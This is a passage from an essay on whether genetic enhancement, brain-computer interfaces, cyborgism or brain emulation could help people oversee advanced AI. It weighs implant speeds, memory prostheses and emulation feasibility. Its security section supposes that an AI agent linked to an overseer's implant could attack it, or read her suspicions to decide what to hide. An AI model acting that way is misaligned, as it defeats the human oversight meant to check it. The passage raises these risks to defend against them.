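These forecasts are about different events. The institute's definition requires an AI system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An automated coder could come decades earlier and produce far more work than people can review, so people may need better ways to oversee AI long before 2050, even if the institute's experts are right.

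The 2050 figure also assumes that most of the panel would agree that such a system exists before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so these answers imply roughly a 60% chance of reaching 2050 without such a system. That would give genetic methods a real chance to raise intelligence first. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason to put the 60% figure lower.

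If the fast forecasts are right, genetics can't affect oversight of the first highly capable systems unless governments or companies halt development for decades. A halt that began in 2030 would have to last until about 2050 for children born through today's embryo selection to help, and nearly a decade longer for children born through repeated selection. The first group would not be worth waiting for, because if 1% of children gained 5.7 IQ points, the number of people in their generation with an IQ of at least 160 would rise by only about 4%.

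A method that worked on adults would change these dates the most, because it could help people who already know the subject. If brain editing worked in 2040, an experienced alignment researcher could benefit that year, while a child born through repeated embryo selection in 2036 would be about four years old.

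## Whether brain-computer interfaces or brain emulation would lift the limit

A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. Like brain editing, it would work on adults, and surgeons have already implanted such devices in people. Some of the best-known figures in AI hope that interfaces will eventually let people merge with AI systems and so keep up with them. Whole-brain emulation, which would copy the brain instead of connecting to it, is further off.

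### The merger argument

Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, thinks people will fall behind AI because they communicate too slowly. Zheng and Meister quote him as saying, "We have a bandwidth problem. You just can't communicate through your fingers." In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, he says that even a benign AI would get bored waiting for a person's few words. If it could communicate at terabits per second, he says, dealing with people would be "like talking to a tree". He wants implants to bring people and AI into closer symbiosis, and he hoped they might carry a megabit per second within about five years.

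Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a different reason in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. According to The Debrief, he argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it would be better to have "one team". He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Dazed quotes him as saying that without one, people might be only the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software). A faster connection would address Musk's worry, but it might not address Altman's, because people and AI systems could still have different interests.

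Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which announced its plans in January 2026 with $252 million in funding from OpenAI and others. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) quotes the company as thinking "in decades rather than years". The company aims to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information with ultrasound, without putting implants into brain tissue. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes brain-computer interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI.

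Neuralink's current trials are for people with paralysis or severe speech loss. According to УНІАН's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, the company plans to begin implanting healthy people by 2030. Musk told Fridman that this should wait until thousands of people had used the device for years at minimal risk, and 21 people had used it by late January 2026.

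### The "Musk illusion"

Zheng and Meister think Musk is wrong about what slows people down. A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as though she could have them all at once, but she can have only one. They call this feeling the Musk illusion. If thought runs at about 10 bits/s, as their survey of human tasks suggests, Musk would communicate through an implant at about that rate too, so he could use a telephone instead. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist not involved in the work, agrees that engineering may be unable to overcome the limit, according to Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*.

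One of Musk's own figures weakens his case for brain-computer interfaces. He points out that people communicate less than one bit per second averaged over a whole day, which is less than 86,400 bits in total. Someone who types at 10 bits/s could send that much in 2.4 hours, so typing speed does not limit her communication for most of the day.

Musk's better argument is that speech compresses ideas. A speaker has to squeeze an idea into a few words, and the listener has to rebuild it, usually with some loss. An implant that sent the idea directly would save both of them effort. But blindfolded cube-solvers, who need no words to take in a cube, process information about as slowly as typists. It is also unclear what an idea without words would look like to another brain or to a computer. Musk concedes that compression may be useful because it makes people work out what matters most.

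Matt Angle runs the implant company Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest in fast interfaces, but he accepts most of the case against Musk. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he says that if human behaviour runs at under 100 bits/s, an implant with complete access to a person's thoughts could send everything she wanted to do over a modem from 1959. He suggests that, on this view, our thinking may be the best candidate for replacement.

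He still defends implants with high data rates, because an implant may have to record a lot of brain activity to extract one slow decision, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. He also thinks patients deserve rich experience, since a sighted person wouldn't swap her sight for a spoken description, even one that contained everything she needed. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't suggest that an implant would make an overseer decide faster.

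### Faster output

An interface could in principle help a person send information faster, take it in faster, or think better. Researchers have made the most progress on sending. To compare results for text, we can convert them as for the typist, at five characters a word and one bit a character:

bits/s = words per minute × 5 ÷ 60

| System | Reported rate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting (2021) | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
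| Attempted speech (2023) | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Attempted typing, BrainGate (2026) | 110 characters a minute | 1.8 |
| Imagined typing, Neuralink (2026) | up to 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Neuralink's aim for speech | 140 words a minute | 11.7 |
| Advanced typist with working hands | 120 words a minute | 10 |

The newer systems are not all faster, but accuracy matters too. The 2023 speech system got about a quarter of the words wrong with a large vocabulary. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a word error rate of 1.6% for the faster of the two BrainGate users. Both users typed at home and could calibrate the device with as few as 30 sentences. The Neuralink rates are the company's own figures, reported in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports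 the aim of 140 words a minute, about the speed of conversation.

Neuralink's most impressive figure is for moving a cursor. Tesla Mag says that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits/s with a mouse, that several participants have reached this range, and that one exceeded 10 bits/s in his first week. In 2017, three patients at Stanford managed 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits/s, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. So there has been real progress, but these figures are not comparable with those for text. Researchers usually have people click on targets in a grid and calculate:

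bits/s = (correct clicks − wrong clicks) × log2(N − 1) ÷ seconds

where N is the number of squares. In a grid of 900, a correct click is worth 9.8 bits, so 10 bits/s is about one click a second. The formula treats every square as equally likely, whereas the next letter of an English word is often easy to guess. If we scored the faster BrainGate user in the same way, with 27 keys and no mistakes, he or she would get 8.6 bits/s instead of 1.8.

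These results are life-changing for people who can't move or speak, but so far implants have only let them convey information about as fast as healthy people using a mouse, and more slowly than a fast typist. That fits Zheng and Meister's prediction but is a weak test of it, because the implants in these trials mostly read brain areas that control movement. Users have to attempt or imagine moving a hand or their mouth, so something other than the speed of thought may be limiting them. Musk's hope of a megabit per second by about 2029 would require a 100,000-fold increase.

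Paradromics reports more than 200 bits/s for its device. That figure measures how much information the hardware can carry, and nobody has shown that a person can communicate at that rate.

Even very fast output would not help an overseer much, because she spends most of her time reading and thinking. Suppose she spends 54 minutes of each hour reading and thinking and six minutes typing. An implant that let her type ten times as fast would save 5.4 minutes, and she would get through about 10% more work. If typing took no time, she would get through 11% more.

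### Faster input

Implants can also write information into the nervous system. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve, have helped more than a million people, many of whom can follow speech. Restoring vision has been harder. Zheng and Meister wrote that people with retinal implants had all remained legally blind, and that the main companies had gone out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Results were better in a trial published in October 2025. Of 32 people with a common form of age-related sight loss who had used a new retinal implant for a year, 26 could read significantly more of an eye chart.

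All these devices replace a sense that someone has lost, and the replacement is poorer than the original. Nobody has shown that an implant lets a person understand a report faster than she could read it. There is little reason to expect this, since healthy eyes already take in far more than anyone can use. Musk says he listens to podcasts at up to twice their normal speed, which would raise a narrator's 160 words a minute to 320. An implant that delivered 3,200 words a minute would help only if the listener could understand them, and research on speed reading suggests that she couldn't.

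### Memory prostheses and added capacity

The closest thing to an implant that improves thinking is a memory prosthesis. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tested one in eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, which is needed to form memories. The patients saw a picture and later had to pick it out from several others. A computer identified the firing patterns that went with correct answers, then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns while the patients looked at new pictures. Their memory scores rose by about 35% over baseline. The same year, Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues stimulated the temporal lobe in 25 patients, but only when brain activity suggested that the patient was about to forget a word. This improved recall by 15%.

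This is evidence that stimulation can improve memory, but the patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory, so healthy people may gain less. The experiments also tested whether people remembered pictures and words for minutes or longer. They don't show that stimulation would let an overseer hold six chunks in mind instead of four, or follow a proof she couldn't follow before. Remembering things for longer may not help her much, because she can already write down almost anything she is afraid of forgetting.

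Adding thinking capacity would presumably require far more connections than current implants have. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, whereas about 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) says that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph is developing a way to map the brain's blood flow by sending ultrasound through the skull, and hopes to record a million separate points. But blood flow takes seconds to respond to brain activity, so the method may show what someone is thinking about but not let them communicate quickly.

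A deeper problem is that nobody knows what signals a computer should send to make a person reason better, and more electrodes wouldn't solve it. Connecting two people's brains might avoid this problem, because neurons can learn to use signals from other neurons, but no experiment has come close to making two people think as one.

### Copying the brain

*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes emulations as well as implants as a solution to AI safety. An implant leaves the person's own neurons doing the thinking at their usual speed. An emulation would replace them with software, so in principle it could run faster, and there could be many copies. Making one would take three steps:

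1. Scan a brain in enough detail to record its neurons and the connections between them.
2. Model how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change.
3. Run the model on a computer, with a simulated or robotic body to give it senses and something to do.

At the simplest level, a model neuron has a voltage V that rises with its input I and otherwise leaks back to a resting value:

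τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + I

The constant τ sets how quickly it leaks. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sends signals to its neighbours and starts again. Real neurons are more complicated, and people disagree about how much of that complexity matters.

If a computer could run an emulation of a reviewer a thousand times as fast as the original, the emulation could read the transcripts from the July attack in about 68 hours instead of 34 working years. A thousand copies running at ordinary speed could finish just as quickly, though they would all share the reviewer's blind spots. A fast emulation might also understand things the original never had time for, since it could spend the equivalent of a thousand years on one proof, but the extra time would not help with a proof the reviewer could never understand.

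Brain mapping has advanced quickly, but a map of a whole human brain is still a long way off. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many. Also in 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a whole brain of 1.2 litres would need about 1.7 billion terabytes. These methods cut the brain into very thin slices, so the person would have to be dead or would die in the process.

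Researchers have used the fly map to simulate the animal's brain with neurons much like the one in the equation. The simulation predicted which neurons take part in tasting sugar and feeding, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of the predictions. But biologists published the wiring diagram of a worm with just 302 neurons in 1986 and still can't reproduce everything the worm does, partly because the diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience.

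The promised speed is some way off too. In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse's cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds. The model was built from general data on mouse brains, so it wasn't a copy of any particular mouse's brain.

### Would the copy still be the overseer?

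Even a perfect emulation might not be what people meant by human oversight. If it ran at a thousand times normal speed, a ten-minute wait for an ordinary colleague's reply would feel to it like a week. It would live through a thousand years in one calendar year, and its values might drift far from those of the person it came from.

An emulation's operators could restart it from a saved copy every few hours to keep it close to the original. But each restart would erase whatever it had learned since the last one, and if an emulation is conscious, restarting it might amount to killing someone. Whoever owned the computer could also pause, edit or delete the emulation, which would make it hard for an emulated overseer to refuse the owner's orders.

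The law is also unsettled, since the EU's AI Act requires oversight by "natural persons" and no court has had to decide whether an emulation is one. If ordinary people had to oversee the emulation, they would face the same speed gap it was supposed to overcome. They might have more reason to trust its motives than an AI system's, but only if they could establish that the copy was accurate. An inaccurate copy could be as hard to judge as any other software. Emulation research might also teach AI developers new ways to build capable systems long before anybody had a faithful copy of a person.

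### Merger without surgery

Musk says that anyone with a phone is "already a cyborg", and Altman wrote in 2017 that humans had begun to merge with machines through phones, social media and search engines. In 2023, some alignment researchers developed a version of this idea called cyborgism. They wanted people to work so closely with a language model that it would extend their own thinking, and they opposed handing tasks over to AI agents.

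One way to do this is to have the model propose several continuations of a text. The person decides where the text goes by choosing one, editing it or returning to an earlier branch. This requires no surgery, and the user can stop at any time.

The person's share of the work is small when measured in bits. Suppose she picks one of eight continuations, each 100 words long. Her choice carries three bits, and at one bit per character the text carries about 500, so she contributes about 0.6% of the information. Her share of the control may be larger, because her choice may determine the whole argument. But she can only choose among what the model offers, and if all eight continuations contain the same mistake, choosing carefully won't remove it.

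The evidence that cyborgism speeds up alignment research is mostly users' own accounts of working with early models. Some users describe becoming so immersed that they no longer felt a clear boundary between their thoughts and the model's text. The same tools could also help people build more capable AI. A record of a user's choices is good training data for a model that makes those choices itself. Since 2023, developers have put most of their effort into agents, which need fewer choices from people.

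### Who is in charge

Musk answers that people would remain the "source of will". He compares an AI system to the cortex, the thinking part of the brain, which in his view is much smarter than the older limbic system but mostly works to satisfy its desires. AI would be a third layer that served the other two. The analogy illustrates what control might look like but gives no reason to expect it. A person's cortex and limbic system grew together in one body and live or die together. An AI system comes from a separate training process, and would serve the person's desires only if someone had succeeded in aligning it. Musk himself describes an AI that serves people in this way as the benign case. So a merger would still require solving alignment.

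Software in brain-computer interfaces already has to guess what the user meant when a brain signal is ambiguous. BrainGate's typing system passes the letters through a language model, which improves accuracy but favours likely words over unlikely ones. If an overseer meant "do not merge" and the system produced "do now merge", one letter would reverse her decision. OpenAI expects AI in future interfaces to go further and "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. The more the AI fills in, the harder it is to tell whether the intent was the user's or the AI's.

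In November 2026, Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* reported that a Neuralink user had given commands to Grok, an AI agent that then carried them out on his computer. РБК-Україна's *Управління iPhone силою думки* reports that he starts by silently saying "Hey Neuralink". Only one person has tested this, and Neuralink has published no figures for speed or accuracy. It could greatly help someone who cannot speak or type. But it only changes how the user's instructions reach the agent, and doesn't make it easier to check what the agent did, which is the harder part of oversight.

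Angle has a similar worry about an AI "copilot" that helps move a paralysed person's robotic arm: the arm may do what she needs without her being in control of it. One way to test for control is to see whether the result reliably changes when she wants something the machine didn't predict. If it does, she has control even when the machine does nearly all the work. Researchers could measure this by occasionally giving users a wrong suggestion and counting how often they overrule it. Users might well overrule fewer wrong suggestions from an implant than from a screen, because people may find it harder to doubt a suggestion that feels like their own idea.

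Even if the arrangement worked, competition would create pressure to remove the human part. In chess, a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone for some years, but the best programs now gain little or nothing from a human partner. An overseer's job is to keep the system doing what people want, so she can be worth having even when she slows it down, but a company losing customers to faster rivals may still decide to do without her.

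### Security

An implant gives an attacker a new way to reach the overseer, and other medical implants have had exploitable flaws. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because someone nearby could have reprogrammed them. An attacker might listen in on a brain implant that only reads signals, or change the commands it sends. If the implant also writes signals, the attacker might affect what the user feels or perceives. Approving or rejecting an action takes one bit, so an attacker would need to change very little to get a dangerous action approved.

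If an overseer's brain implant is connected to an AI agent, the agent itself could attack the implant. The implant would be one more channel to protect, like the software store that OpenAI's agents used in July. The simplest precaution is to have the overseer confirm important decisions on a separate device, such as an ordinary keyboard. This takes a few seconds, which matters little if the decision took her an hour.

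Privacy is a related problem. *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) reports that Neuralink's device picks up deliberate attempts to speak or move and does not read stray thoughts. But that boundary may not be firm. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded words that people only imagined saying, and could sometimes detect numbers when participants counted silently without being asked to say anything. The team also showed that a device can prevent this by ignoring inner speech until the user thinks of a password. An overseer would want such a lock, since an AI system that could detect her suspicions could use them to decide what to hide.

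Companies may want the data too. The same Russian report says that the Australian Human Rights Commission looked at 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that 24 could sell their users' data. Neuralink was not among the 30. The company that made an implant may also no longer exist when the device needs a repair or a security update, as the patients with abandoned retinal implants show. An overseer could not replace a compromised brain implant as quickly as a laptop, because it would take brain surgery.
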